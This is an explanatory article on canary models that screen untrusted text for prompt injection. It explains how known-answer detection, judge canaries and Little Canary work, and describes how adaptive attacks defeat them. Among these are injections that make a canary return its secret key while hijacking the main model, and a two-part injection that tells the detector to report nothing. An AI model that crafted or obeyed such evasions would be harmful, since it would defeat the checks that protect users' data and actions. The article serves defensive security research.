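# Whether a canary model can be compromised by the injection it is meant to catch

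## What a canary model is and what it is supposed to guarantee

A canary model is a language model that reads untrusted text before a more powerful main model, which does the real task and may have access to passwords and private files, or permission to send email. The name comes from the caged canaries that miners once carried underground because bad air overcame the birds before it overcame people. An attack hidden in the text should be exposed when the canary reads it, or do its damage there, where it can do little harm. But both are language models, so text that hijacks the main model may also defeat the canary.

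### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is an attack in which text placed in material a model reads makes the model follow the attacker's instructions instead of its user's or developer's. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C describes a system that scores CVs for recruiters. A candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to approve it for interview, and the model does so. The candidate doesn't need access to the recruiter's computers, because the recruiter gives the CV to the model.

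Prompt injection works because an application joins its own instructions and the outside material into one prompt, and the model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all of it. Databases once had a similar weakness, SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form ran as a database command. Programmers fixed that with parameterised queries, which make the database engine always treat the typed text as data. David C doubts that language models will ever get an equivalent, and Fortune (2025) quotes OpenAI as calling prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

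*Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) formally defines prompt injection. Let *f* be the model, *s* the application's instruction and *x* the outside data. The application computes *f*(*s* ⊕ *x*), where ⊕ means joining two texts. The attacker controls only *x*, and alters it so that the model carries out the attacker's task instead of the intended one. An injection therefore succeeds or fails against a particular model under a particular instruction. A canary uses a different instruction and usually a different model, so the definition does not imply that the same altered text will succeed against both, or that it will fail against either.

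### The arrangement, and three kinds of canary

In outline, a canary system works like this:

1. Untrusted text arrives, for example a web page, an email or a user's message.
2. Ordinary software sends the text to the canary with an instruction, and gives the canary no tools or secrets.
3. The software checks the canary's output against a rule.
4. Depending on the result, it blocks the text or lets something through to the main model. That something may be the original text or the canary's own extract from it.

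The developer also has to choose what happens when the check gives no clear answer, for example because the canary times out. The system can either let the text through (failing open) or block it (failing closed).

Canaries differ in what they do in step 2. A probe canary gets a simple job with a predictable result, and its designers want attacks to hijack it because the software looks for signs of hijacking. Hermes Labs' *Read the Behavior, Not the Input* describes one such system, Little Canary, which runs untrusted input through a deliberately weak model and looks for signs such as a sudden change of persona. A judge canary is asked directly whether the text is safe. The gate in *Canary*, from GitHub's research group GitHub Next, is a judge canary, and its developers warn that untrusted text may be written to persuade the analyser to overlook what the text contains. A reader canary extracts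 information from the text and passes it on, so the main model never has to see the original. Willison (2023) proposed a "quarantined" model for this role in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* and told developers to expect it to "go rogue at any moment".

The word "compromised" therefore means something different for each.

| Kind | What a hijack of the canary is | How an attack gets past |
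|---|---|---|
| Probe | The signal that software looks for | The probe's output looks normal, yet the text hijacks the main model |
| Judge | The failure | The judge returns "safe", through manipulation or plain error |
| Reader | The condition its designers assume from the start | The reader's output carries instructions to the main model |

A probe can end up in the right-hand column in two ways. The text may have no effect on the probe, perhaps because the probe is too weak a model to follow it, or the text may hijack the probe and still leave output that passes the check. Only the second case is a compromised canary in the everyday sense, but the main model is equally exposed in both.

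### What isolation can guarantee

People who call a canary "safe" may mean any of three guarantees. Containment means that a hijacked canary cannot act on the outside world. Non-propagation means that a hijacked canary's output cannot carry instructions to the main model. Detection means that text the canary passes will not hijack the main model.

A sandbox, meaning an isolated environment without network access, tools or private files, can provide containment by itself, but not the other two guarantees. Even containment requires care with the canary's output, which has to leave the sandbox. Willison points out that a model with access to private data can leak it without any tools, by putting the data in a web link for the user to click or in an image address that loads automatically on the user's screen. The sandbox has to keep private data away from the canary, or the surrounding software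 has to block such links and images.

Non-propagation depends on what the software forwards. Willison's rule is that the main model must never receive unfiltered text from the quarantined one. He allows an exception when ordinary code can verify that the output is one of a fixed set of categories. If the quarantined model may answer only "invoice", "complaint" or "other", a hijacked model can still pick the wrong category, which may matter a good deal, but it cannot send the main model an instruction. For free text such as a summary, Willison has the main model handle only a variable name, while ordinary software stores the summary and displays it to the user. He called his own solution "pretty bad", mainly because it is complicated to build and a single implementation mistake can defeat the protection.

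Isolating the canary does not help it detect attacks. When a probe or a judge passes a text, the main model reads the original, with any attack still in it. Even if the canary ran in a perfect sandbox, touched nothing and returned a single word, the main model could still send the user's files to a stranger. The detection guarantee is a claim about how two models respond to the same text, so supporting it requires measuring both responses.

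Recent practical advice leans away from relying on detection. David C recommends safeguards outside the language model that limit what the system can do, over attempts to keep malicious text from reaching it. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) discusses "AI firewalling", in which an intermediary classifies inputs before the agent reads them, and reports that such systems do not usually catch fully developed attacks. OpenAI says these attacks have come to resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people through plausible stories, so recognising one is like recognising a lie, often without the context needed to check it. OpenAI sees many attacks but gives no catch rates, so its report is testimony rather than measurement. The report also concerns judges, whereas a probe has to react to a lie but doesn't have to recognise it.

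### Where the doubt came from

People began to doubt that models could guard other models soon after the term "prompt injection" was coined. In September 2022, the engineer Riley Goodside asked OpenAI's GPT-3 to translate a sentence into French. The sentence contained an instruction to ignore that request and print a joke phrase, and GPT-3 printed the phrase. The programmer Simon Willison named the problem the next day in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022).

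*You can't solve AI security problems with more AI* (Willison, 2022) appeared five days later. People were already proposing to run a model over incoming text first to look for injections, or over the output to look for signs of one. Willison quotes a counter-example by Marco Bueno, an injection with one part written for the main model and another that instructs the injection detector to report that nothing happened.

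Willison's argument is broader than Bueno's half-joking remark. Programmers know how to prevent SQL injection, he says, and if an attack gets through, they can find and correct the mistake that allowed it. With a second model, nobody can know whether the vulnerability is fixed, because nobody fully understands what either model will do. He argues that a defence that works 99% of the time is no good against people who look for the other 1%. Filters can also block legitimate uses, since a translation service with an injection filter could not translate an article about prompt injection. He allows that 95% might be enough for some applications, and ends by saying he hopes he is wrong.

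These arguments don't apply equally to every canary. Bueno's trick threatens judges most directly, because an attacker can try to dictate a judge's verdict. A probe gives no verdict, so the attacker has to find text that leaves the probe's behaviour looking ordinary. The point about the 1% applies to any detector but matters little for containment, which doesn't depend on the canary getting anything right.

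In December 2022, a small company called Aligned AI publicly tested a judge of this sort. Its post, *Using GPT-Eliezer against ChatGPT Jailbreaking*, proposed that a separate model examine every prompt before ChatGPT received it. The target was jailbreaking, in which users persuade a model to ignore its safety rules, but the design is the same as for injection. Aligned AI instructed the judge to act as Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher known for his pessimism, and warned it that malicious hackers had written some of the prompts. The judge had to answer yes or no and then explain its answer. The post also suggests a second evaluator to guard the first. It gives a 95% chance that someone would break this exact approach within a week, and a 70% chance that variants would still be useful for AI short of superintelligence.

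Readers found ways to defeat the judge in the comments. Their main objection was that it received the untrusted prompt through the same channel as its instructions, with no reliable boundary between them, which is the weakness it was supposed to guard against. Aligned AI agreed that a boundary was needed and suggested random marker strings as a stopgap, but one reader expected long prompts to defeat those too. Others complained of false alarms. One tried four harmless requests, including one for ideas for a ten-year-old's birthday, and the judge rejected them all. Several noticed that the judge gave its verdict before its reasons, so the reasons could not have informed the verdict.

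When an early commenter in the thread got a suspicious prompt past the judge, someone replied that the judge appeared to be correct, since ChatGPT produced nothing dangerous when given the same prompt. This defence is fair, because text that gets past the judge does no damage if it has no effect on the main model. Commenters then searched for and found prompts that both got past the judge and affected the main model.

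Liu and colleagues later tested a version of this judge on GPT-4, under the name "naive LLM-based detection". Its miss rate, to two decimal places, was zero on all seven tasks. It also raised false alarms on between 15% and 93% of clean texts, depending on the task, with the worst results on texts from hate-speech and spam detection. A detector that flags nearly every text will miss few injections. The attack was also not designed to evade a detector, so the test doesn't show how the judge would handle the kind of trick Bueno had in mind. Versions of the prompt are still used as a baseline in *Attention is All You Need to Defend Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) and *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026).

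*Canary*, a small Python framework published in October 2023, instead uses a probe. It gives a weakly protected model the user's message and a random key, and asks it to copy both into a fixed format. This is related to known-answer detection, which checks for a secret key. Ordinary code compares the output with the expected copy, passing the message to the main model if they match and otherwise treating it as a possible injection. The instructions permit the message to change the output, which makes the canary easier to disturb. The published example names its checking function `is_prompt_injection` but has it return "true" for a clean message, so a developer who relied on the name would block clean messages and let suspected injections through.

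The framework's author says the main assumption is that the canary has weaker protections than the main model. If that holds for every attack, anything strong enough to hijack the main model will disturb the canary first. But he warns that some inputs could pass the canary and still exploit the main system, because the canary's task is very simple and complex chains of model calls are generally easier to subvert than simple ones. He recommends using the canary alongside other defences. There is also some evidence that a small model may not be easier to hijack. Across the ten models that Liu and colleagues tested, injections tended to succeed more often on larger models (a correlation of 0.63 with model size), and they suspected that larger models are better at following instructions, including the attacker's. Ten models from 2023 can't settle the matter, but a model clearly isn't easier to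 hijack just because it is weaker.

### The joint miss

The exchange in the GPT-Eliezer comments points to the quantity that matters. A joint miss is an attack that hijacks the main model and raises no alarm at the canary. Its probability is

P(joint miss) = P(main hijacked) × P(no alarm, given main hijacked)

The first factor describes the main model alone. The second describes the main model and the canary together, and is harder to know. Developers usually advertise the share of all attacks that the canary flags, which does not appear in the formula.

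Suppose a tester sends 1,000 attacks, 50 of which would work on the main model alone. The canary flags 900 and misses 100, so its detection rate is 90%. If its misses are unrelated to the main model's weaknesses, it will miss about 10% of those 50, and about 5 attacks will get through. But if the attacks that work on the main model are also harder for the canary to detect, the 50 might include 40 of its 100 misses, and 40 attacks would get through.

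| | Misses independent | Misses overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous attacks flagged | 45 | 10 |
| Dangerous attacks missed (joint misses) | 5 | 40 |
| Other attacks flagged | 855 | 890 |
| Other attacks missed | 95 | 60 |
| Headline detection rate | 90% | 90% |

The canary stops nine tenths of the otherwise successful attacks in the first case and one fifth in the second. The headline rate is the same in both because most of the attacks it counts, 950 of the 1,000, would have failed anyway. A canary with a 90% rate here could miss any number of the 50 attacks that would otherwise succeed, from none to all of them.

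People often multiply the two miss rates as if they were independent. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) works through such a calculation, then warns that it fails when the judge and the main model come from the same provider, because the judge will fail on the input that fooled the main model. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how far off the multiplication can be by testing gates that check an AI agent's proposed actions on 560 actions they should block. Two language-model judges each missed 10.5% of the actions. If their misses were independent, both would have missed the same action 1.1% of the time, but the actual rate was 5.2%. A layer of fixed text-matching rules combined with one judge missed 1.3%, close to the predicted 1.4%.

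Yang also found that adding a set of cloud-security rules cut the rule layer's miss rate by a fifth but caught nothing that any group of three judges had let through, so the system as a whole did not improve. These numbers don't carry over to canaries, because the gates checked actions rather than read text, and the overlap was between two guards rather than between a guard and the model it guards. They are still a reason not to assume that language models are independent without checking.

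*Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) reports the usual score for how well a detector ranks attacks above clean text, but it also counts how many successful attacks each detector stops, which is closer to the right quantity. Its detectors are simple classifiers that read the main model's internal state, rather than canaries. The corresponding test for a canary is to run every attack on the unprotected main model first, then compute the canary's miss rate on only the attacks that succeeded.

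Even that rate applies only to a particular collection of attacks. Someone drawing at random from the 1,000 attacks above would need about 200 tries on average to hit a joint miss in the independent case, and 25 in the overlapping one. An adaptive attacker knows the defence and designs the attack around it instead of drawing at random. Yang did not test against such an attacker, and warns that even near-independence between two gates does not assure protection against an attack aimed at the cases both miss.

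## Known-answer detection: a canary that must repeat a secret

Known-answer detection gives a probe canary a random string, called the key, and an instruction to repeat the key once and ignore the text that follows. The untrusted text comes next in the same prompt. If the canary's output lacks the key, the software treats this as a sign that the text diverted the canary from its instruction, and blocks the text.

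The rule fits on one line. Let *g* be the canary, *k* the key, *d* the detection instruction that contains the key, and *x* the untrusted text:

flag *x* if *k* does not appear in *g*(*d* ⊕ *x*)

The defender draws the key at random from about eight billion seven-letter strings, so an attacker has no realistic chance of guessing it and writing it into the text beforehand. It turned out that a canary can return the key without following *d*, although the designers naturally inferred that it could not.

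The idea comes from a 2022 social media post by the investor and programmer Yohei Nakajima, which *PromptLocate* (2025) describes as a brief suggestion. Liu and colleagues turned it into a defined method and tested it in their 2023 benchmark.

### Early tests with untrained models

Liu and colleagues used GPT-4 as both the canary and the main model. Against their strongest attack, the canary missed between 0% and 12% of contaminated texts, depending on the application's task. It raised no false alarms on six of the seven tasks and flagged 7% of clean texts on the other. The GPT-Eliezer judge flagged far more clean texts in the same benchmark.

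The canary caught every text from one of four simpler attacks, but the other three got 53%, 76% and 86% of their texts past it when the application's task was correcting grammar. All three were less effective than the strongest attack against GPT-4 in its main role. An attack that is more effective against the main model may also disturb the canary more, which would make the attack easier to catch.

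Liu and colleagues also checked what the missed texts did to the main model. In the 86% case, GPT-4 correctly carried out the attacker's task on 88% of the texts that the canary had passed. Multiplied together, these figures mean that about three quarters of all the attacks in that test got past the canary and then succeeded against the main model. The same model repeated the key when asked for it, then obeyed the attacker when asked to correct grammar. The benchmark covered only one wording of the detection instruction and no adaptive attacker. Liu and colleagues left other wordings and adaptive attackers for later work.

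*Attention is All You Need to Defend Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* later tested the untrained check on five open models of six to eight billion parameters, using 5,000 contaminated and 5,000 clean texts. Each model served as its own canary. The last column below shows how often the attacks hijacked each model in its main role with no defence, measured on 1,000 of the contaminated texts.

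| Model | Contaminated texts missed | Clean texts flagged | Hijacked in its main role |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGLM | 48.8% | 7.9% | 85.9% |
| Dolly | 8.4% | 81.1% | 72.1% |
| Falcon | 3.8% | 81.8% | 84.9% |
| LLaMA2 | 43.8% | 9.5% | 67.1% |
| LLaMA3 | 99.5% | 0.0% | 60.8% |

Dolly and Falcon missed few attacks, but they usually failed to repeat the key even when the text was clean, so their low miss rates mean little. LLaMA3, by contrast, repeated the key for almost every contaminated text, although the attacks hijacked it 60.8% of the time in its main role. The canary check must therefore have missed nearly all of the attacks that succeeded against LLaMA3.

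In *BASIS*, Qin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found a similar split between models. They scored the check on a scale where 1 means perfect separation of attacked and clean texts and 0.5 means chance. It scored 0.98 with Gemma2-2B and Mistral-Nemo, 0.61 with Llama 3.1 8B, and 0.50 with three Qwen3 models of 0.6, 8 and 32 billion parameters. They explain that a model that resists injections keeps returning the key, while an easily hijacked model fails to return it. On this account, the check measures how susceptible the canary is to injections rather than whether the text contains one. The result for the smallest Qwen3 model adds to the evidence that a weak model is not always a sensitive probe.

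Their explanation needs qualifying, because Qwen3-8B was not immune to the attacks. When it was asked to classify a text's sentiment, the attacks hijacked it in 178 of 500 cases under the most basic of six task instructions, in 265 under the next, and in none under the two most protective. So the check measures susceptibility *under the detection instruction*, which can differ a lot from susceptibility under the main model's instruction. The detection instruction is short and explicitly tells the model to ignore what follows, which probably makes it harder to override than the instructions in many real applications.

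### DataSentinel: training the canary to be easier to hijack

In *DataSentinel*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2025) tried to fix the method by fine-tuning the canary (training an existing model further) to make it *more* vulnerable to prompt injection. A canary that follows injected instructions more readily will fail to repeat the key more often when an attack is present, but it must still repeat the key when the text is clean.

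They also wanted the canary to withstand an adaptive attacker, so they set up the training as a game between an attacker and a trainer. Let *f* be the main model, *s* its task instruction, *x*′ a contaminated text and *y*′ the output that the attacker wants from the main model. The loss ℓ(*a*, *b*) is a number that gets smaller as a model's output *b* gets closer to a desired output *a*. The attacker chooses *x*′ to make this quantity as large as possible:

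A(*x*′) = −ℓ(*k*, *g*(*d* ⊕ *x*′)) − α ℓ(*y*′, *f*(*s* ⊕ *x*′))

The first term is largest when the canary returns the key, and the second, weighted by α, is largest when the main model produces the attacker's output. An attacker who scores high on both has achieved a joint miss, so the training optimizes the right quantity.

The trainer then adjusts the canary *g* to solve

min over *g* of [ average of max over *x*′ of A(*x*′) + β × average of ℓ(*k*, *g*(*d* ⊕ *x*)) ]

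where the last average runs over clean texts *x*, and β sets the price of false alarms. In words, the trainer looks for the canary that does best against the attack that is worst for it, provided that it still repeats the key on clean text. The trainer cannot change the main model, so only the canary's part of A responds to training.

Nobody can solve this problem exactly. Liu and colleagues approximated it by alternating between the two players for three rounds, each with 10 steps for the attacker and 500 for the canary. The simulated attacker is stronger than a real one because it knows the key, but weaker because it may vary only one short string, which it reuses in every text. This restriction saves computing time. The training data were 500 summarisation tasks, and the whole process took about three hours on one graphics processor, which cost about 90 cents to rent.

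Liu and colleagues tested a trained Mistral-7B canary, with LLaMA3-8B-Instruct as the main model, on 35,700 contaminated texts from nine known attacks, and the results looked excellent. The canary missed at most 7% of contaminated texts for any combination of attack and task, and it flagged at most 1% of clean texts. Untrained Mistral-7B missed up to 21% on one of the strongest attacks and flagged up to 10% of clean texts. When the researchers optimised that attack against four other main models, the trained canary still missed at most 1%. Each check took 1.6 seconds, while the main model took 15.3 seconds to do its own work. A canary with one billion parameters did about as well in 0.7 seconds.

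Liu and colleagues then attacked their own system with access to the weights of both models and the wording of the detection instruction, but not the key. Two handwritten attacks got no texts past the trained canary. An optimised attack got at most 6% of its texts past it on six of the seven application tasks. The same kind of attack, tailored to an untrained canary, got 18% to 53% past on those six tasks. It got 16% to 43% past a canary trained without the simulated attacker. Most of the improvement on these attacks therefore comes from training against the simulated attacker.

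On the seventh task, where the application and the attacker both wanted sentiment analysis, the optimised attack got 87% of its texts past the trained canary and succeeded against the main model every time. The attacker only needed to make the main model give the wrong answer on the task it already had. Text that does this may contain no instruction at all, so a probe would have no injected instruction to follow. Liu and colleagues compare such texts to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a model misclassify them. Researchers have long found these hard to detect when the attacker knows the detector.

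The method can also produce false positives. A chatbot user may paste in a document along with a legitimate instruction about how to process it, and a canary that reacts to any instruction may flag the input. Liu and colleagues suggest giving the canary the chat history to reduce such mistakes.

### One hardened model in both roles

One objection to making the canary weaker is that a developer could instead use a model trained to resist injections as both the canary and the main model. If a text cannot distract the model from repeating a key, it seems unlikely to distract the same model from its real work.

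Liu and colleagues tested this with two hardened models, one trained with StruQ and the other with SecAlign, methods that teach a model to ignore instructions inside data. The application was meant to detect hate speech, and the attacker used an optimised adaptive attack on the system to get sentiment analysis instead. Each joint-miss figure in this table is the product of the two figures above it.

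| | StruQ | SecAlign |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that the canary missed | 99% | 95% |
| Missed attacks that hijacked the main model | 5% | 4% |
| Joint misses, as a share of all attacks | about 5% | about 4% |
| Score on the application's task, no attack | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Score on the application's task, missed attacks | 0.45 | 0.50 |

The objection is partly right. Most of the texts that failed to disturb the model as a canary also failed to hijack it as the main model. But some did hijack the main model, even though the weights were identical in both roles. Liu and colleagues' explanation is that whether a model follows an injected instruction depends on the other instruction in its context, which differs between the canary and the main model.

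Almost all the protection in this arrangement came from the main model's own resistance. The canary flagged 1% of the attacks with StruQ and 5% with SecAlign, so it could have lowered the rate of successful attacks by at most 1 and 5 percentage points, respectively. A developer who measured only how often attacks got past both models might wrongly credit the canary for the low rate.

The attacks also lowered the model's score on hate-speech detection by 0.20 in both cases, far more than the 4% or 5% of hijacks would explain. An injection can therefore disrupt the main model's work even when it doesn't make the model do the attacker's task. The experiment used only one pair of tasks, so the exact rates may not hold elsewhere.

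### A returned key does not prove that the canary obeyed

A few months after DataSentinel appeared, *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM* (Choudhary, Anshumaan and colleagues, 2025) identified a flaw in the inference behind known-answer detection. The attacker does not know the key, but the canary's prompt has to contain both the key and the untrusted text. An instruction in that text can therefore refer to the key without containing it, and a canary that obeys the instruction can return the key. The software then detects the key and passes the text. Random markers that a reader canary must reproduce in its output have the same weakness.

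Choudhary and colleagues split the canary's miss rate into two parts:

miss rate = ε₁ + ε₂ × *I*

Here ε₁ is the probability that the canary ignores the injection, follows the detection instruction and returns the key, which is an ordinary detection error. ε₂ is the probability that the canary follows the injection instead. The indicator *I* is 1 if following the injection produces the key, and 0 otherwise.

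An ordinary attack asks for something unrelated to the key, so *I* is 0 and the miss rate is ε₁. An adaptive attacker can make *I* equal to 1, which raises the miss rate to ε₁ + ε₂. The canary's designers wanted ε₂ to be high because obeying the injection was supposed to trigger detection.

This is why DataSentinel's training backfires. Fine-tuning lowers ε₁ by teaching the canary to abandon the detection instruction when another instruction is present, but the canary then mostly follows the other instruction, which raises ε₂. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a canary ignores 20% of injections, obeys 70%, and does something else for the remaining 10%. It misses 20% of ordinary attacks and 90% of adaptive ones, because an adaptive attack raises an alarm only when the canary follows neither instruction. If training changes those rates to 1%, 97% and 2%, the canary misses only 1% of ordinary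 attacks but 98% of adaptive ones.

Choudhary and colleagues first tested whether the released DataSentinel canary would behave like this. They used 500 random keys and set up the test so that the output showed which instruction the canary had followed. The canary returned the key by obeying the injected text 94.8% of the time.

Their full attack is text that makes the canary return the key and the main model carry out the attacker's task. They assumed an attacker who could query both models, knew the wording of the detection instruction and controlled the whole untrusted text, but had no access to the models' weights and did not know the key. They wrote the attack by hand, without optimisation. They used each of seven tasks in turn as the attacker's task, with 600 test texts for each. The main models were GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet, Llama 4 Scout and DeepSeek R1.

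The table shows the canary's detection rate, which does not depend on the main model, and the attack's success on Claude 4 Sonnet with and without the canary.

| Attacker's task | Detected by the canary | Success without the canary | Success with the canary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate sentence detection | 11.8% | 64.8% | 58.2% |
| Grammar correction | 2.5% | 51.7% | 50.3% |
| Hate-speech detection | 1.3% | 64.5% | 64.5% |
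| Language inference | 12.7% | 85.3% | 74.2% |
| Sentiment analysis | 6.3% | 93.8% | 88.8% |
| Spam detection | 5.0% | 89.0% | 84.3% |
| Summarisation | 53.5% | 35.8% | 14.4% |

The success scores measure how well the main model did the attacker's task. Summaries and grammar corrections earn partial credit, so a low score on those tasks does not mean that the attack usually failed. On six of the seven tasks, the canary detected less than 13% of the attacks and lowered the success score by 11 percentage points or less. The 88.8% for sentiment analysis was the highest score for any main model. The highest scores for the other main models were 72.8% for GPT-4.1, 71.3% for DeepSeek R1 and 53.0% for Llama 4 Scout.

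Summarisation was the exception, and it was also the task that DataSentinel's developers had used in training. The canary detected 53.5% of the attacks there and flagged almost no clean texts. Choudhary and colleagues call that detection rate hardly better than chance, which is too harsh, because a detector that flagged half of all texts at random would also flag half of the clean ones. The result suggests that training helps somewhat on the kind of task it covers, though nearly half of the attacks still got through.

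Another comparison by Choudhary and colleagues, between the trained canary and untrained Mistral-7B, is weaker than it looks. They report that the untrained model missed only 5% to 12% of the adaptive attacks, while the trained canary missed 47% to 99%, and conclude that training made detection worse. But in their tests the untrained model also flagged 79% to 100% of clean texts. It seldom missed an attack because it seldom returned the key for any text. Liu and colleagues had measured a false-alarm rate of at most 10% for untrained Mistral-7B, and the later paper does not explain the difference. The direct measurements of the trained canary do not depend on this comparison, and they are enough to show that the detection guarantee fails.

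The two handwritten attacks in the DataSentinel paper had the same aim as this one, and the trained canary caught both. When researchers in another paper attacked the same canary with a different text, detection on most tasks fell from nearly 100% to below 13%.

### Attempts at repair

Choudhary and colleagues consider three repairs and reject them all, though by argument rather than experiment. A developer could train the canary on attacks of the new kind, but an attacker can phrase the same request in practically unlimited ways. The goal also conflicts with itself, because the canary would have to obey injected instructions in general while refusing the ones that lead to the key.

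Hiding the wording of the detection instruction does not remove the problem either. The canary's instruction has a fixed answer, while the answer to the main model's instruction depends on the text, and an attacker may be able to exploit that difference without knowing the exact words. Choudhary and colleagues expect such attacks to get easier as models get better at following instructions.

The remaining idea is to check every slice of the text separately, in case one contains the injection without the part that fools the canary. The attacker may leave no such slice, and checking them all is impractical. A text of 1,000 tokens has about 500,000 continuous slices, which would take more than nine days to check at DataSentinel's 1.6 seconds each. Choudhary and colleagues conclude that a robust detector must give up the requirement that the canary follow the injection. That would turn the probe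 into a judge and give it the same problems that judges have.

A second team soon got past DataSentinel. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested twelve published defences against strong adaptive attacks. For DataSentinel they used reinforcement learning, in which a model proposes attacks and improves from feedback on how well they work. These attacks got past the canary in every case tested, and the main model did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as with no defence. They used only two tasks, sentiment analysis and spam detection, but they found attacks in a quite different way from writing one by hand.

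The canary also misses attacks that nobody designed to evade it. *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (2026) tested DataSentinel on queries that try to make a model reveal its hidden instructions, and it caught only 38.3% of them. DataSentinel's developers had reported no misses on one optimised attack with the same purpose. The results probably differ because many of the newer queries ask for the information without trying to override anything. In *Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents* (2025), the attacker writes a tool description that makes an AI agent choose the attacker's tool, and untrained known-answer detection missed every malicious description. Text that sways a choice may give the canary no competing instruction to follow, much like the sentiment-analysis case above.

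In known-answer detection, the canary has to read both the key and the untrusted text, so the text can always refer to the key. Recent work therefore checks the model's internal state instead of its output. Two such systems apply a small trained classifier to the main model's attention weights, which determine how much each earlier token influences what the model computes next. These systems need no separate canary or secret answer.

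Rennervate, the system in *Attention is All You Need to Defend Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, measures how much attention the first few tokens of the model's response give to each token of the outside text. It marks the tokens that seem to belong to an injection and can delete them, which lets the application finish its work instead of rejecting the whole text. On the five models in the paper's first table, it missed between 0.3% and 1.8% of contaminated texts. Deletion reduced the share of attacks that hijacked LLaMA3 from 60.8% to 0.2%.

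BASIS, the system from Qin and colleagues, decides whether to block outside text before the main model writes anything. For each attention head, one of the parallel units that compute attention, it measures the share of attention given to the developer's instruction rather than to the outside text. One classifier uses these shares to predict whether the text contains an injection, and another predicts whether the injection will hijack the model. The system blocks the text only if both predictions are positive. The joint-miss rate is the share of all attacks that both pass the check and hijack the model. For Qwen3-8B on sentiment classification, Qin and colleagues report a rate of 1.6% under the most basic task instruction and 3.8% under the next. BASIS therefore missed 8 of the 178 attacks that would hijack the model under the first instruction and 19 of the 265 under the second. It blocked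 at most 12.4% of the attacks that the model would have resisted, while most of the other detectors in the comparison blocked all of them.

Both systems need access to the main model's internal state, which developers who rent a closed model usually do not have. They also lose the separation that made a canary attractive, because the main model has to process the attack. The untrusted text can no longer pass the check by making a model print the right string, but it still influences the attention weights that the classifiers use.

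The developers of both systems tested them against adaptive attackers. Qin and colleagues let the attacker see the classifiers' scores, and the Rennervate paper reports that its system held up against attackers with and without access to the model's internals. These tests were more demanding than the ones untrained known-answer detection faced in 2023, but in both cases the developers were attacking their own system. DataSentinel also did well against its developers' attacks, except in the sentiment-analysis case, before two other teams defeated it. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) treats detectors like DataSentinel as one layer of a defence, to use alongside limits on the main model's permissions.

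## Little Canary: a weak model placed in front of a strong one

Little Canary is an open-source program that runs untrusted text through a small model and searches the response for signs of hijacking. Unlike known-answer detection, it does not require the response to contain a known answer. Hermes Labs, Roli Bosch's engineering studio, released the program in February 2026. The studio has also documented what the surrounding software does with the response, which lets readers examine the canary's isolation one path at a time.

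### How the check works

Hermes Labs' *Little Canary* (2026), the documentation for version 0.3.0, describes these steps:

1. A filter compares the message with a list of known attack patterns. It also decodes the message from several common encodings and checks the results. This takes about a millisecond.
2. The software sends the original message to the canary. By default this is Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, which can run on an ordinary computer and takes about a quarter of a second.
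3. Ordinary code searches the canary's response for signs of hijacking. For example, the canary may take on a new persona, follow an instruction in the message or reveal its own instructions.
4. The software returns a verdict, and the application uses it to decide whether the main model gets the message.

The developer chooses one of three modes. Block mode blocks every message the software detects as an attack. Advisory mode blocks nothing, but produces a warning that the application adds to the main model's system prompt (the developer's standing instructions). The main model still reads every attack in this mode, so the canary helps only if the main model acts on the warning. Full mode blocks obvious attacks and produces a warning for ambiguous ones.

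The canary runs at temperature zero, a setting that makes a model always choose the most likely next token. The same message should therefore always get the same response. Hermes Labs calls the check "closer to a diff than a judgment", a diff being a comparison between two versions of a file. That description fits known-answer detection better, because Little Canary has no expected response to compare with. It has a list of bad signs. If *R* is that list, *g* the canary, *d* its instruction and *x* the message, then the rule is:

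flag *x* if any pattern in *R* matches *g*(*d* ⊕ *x*)

Little Canary's software passes the text by default if the small model produces nonsense that matches no pattern, whereas a known-answer canary's software would block it because the key is missing. Version 0.2.0 also counted an unusually long or short response as a sign, which would catch some of these cases.

### The argument for a weak canary

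Hermes Labs argues for using a weak model as the guard, because a weak model is easier to hijack and a more complete hijack leaves clearer signs. Developers usually want their strongest model in that role. An attack doesn't have to resemble any earlier one to be detected, because the software checks its effect on the weak model.

Others have had the same idea. Elif's Newsletter's *The Canary in the Prompt* describes a canary that only has to echo a text, and points out that a large, well-trained model might echo an attack perfectly and so detect nothing. A similar tool, *canary-scan*, advertises "weak models as sensitive sensors". OpenClaw's *Prompt injection*, a guide for users of its agent software, offers some practical support for the premise, warning that smaller or older models are "markedly easier to steer".

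The premise doesn't guarantee detection, though. Let *M* be the set of texts that hijack the main model, and *C* the set that raise an alarm at the canary. Guaranteed detection requires every text in *M* to be in *C*. Weakening the canary may make *C* larger, but even a much larger *C* can leave out some of *M*. Hermes Labs says that the canary falls for attacks that the main model might resist, and calls this "the point". Catching an attack that the main model would have resisted saves the cost of calling that model and may reveal that someone is attacking, but it doesn't prevent a hijack.

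The word "weak" is also ambiguous. A model may have little training in resisting hostile instructions, or it may lack the ability to carry out complicated ones. A good probe would have only the first weakness, but small models often have both. If only the main model can understand an encoded message, the canary may show no sign of compromise when it reads text that hijacks the main model. In Hermes Labs' own tests, encoded attacks tied for the lowest detection rate, at 40%, even though the filter decodes common encodings. The smallest Qwen3 model in the BASIS tests was a similarly poor probe. Testing is needed to find out how often attacks on strong models also work on weak ones, because the argument for using a weak canary doesn't establish this.

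Hermes Labs plans to fine-tune a canary to be even more susceptible to injection. DataSentinel did this too, and it gave attackers more control over the canary's response. Against Little Canary, an attacker would only need the response to avoid the signs on the list, not to contain a secret key.

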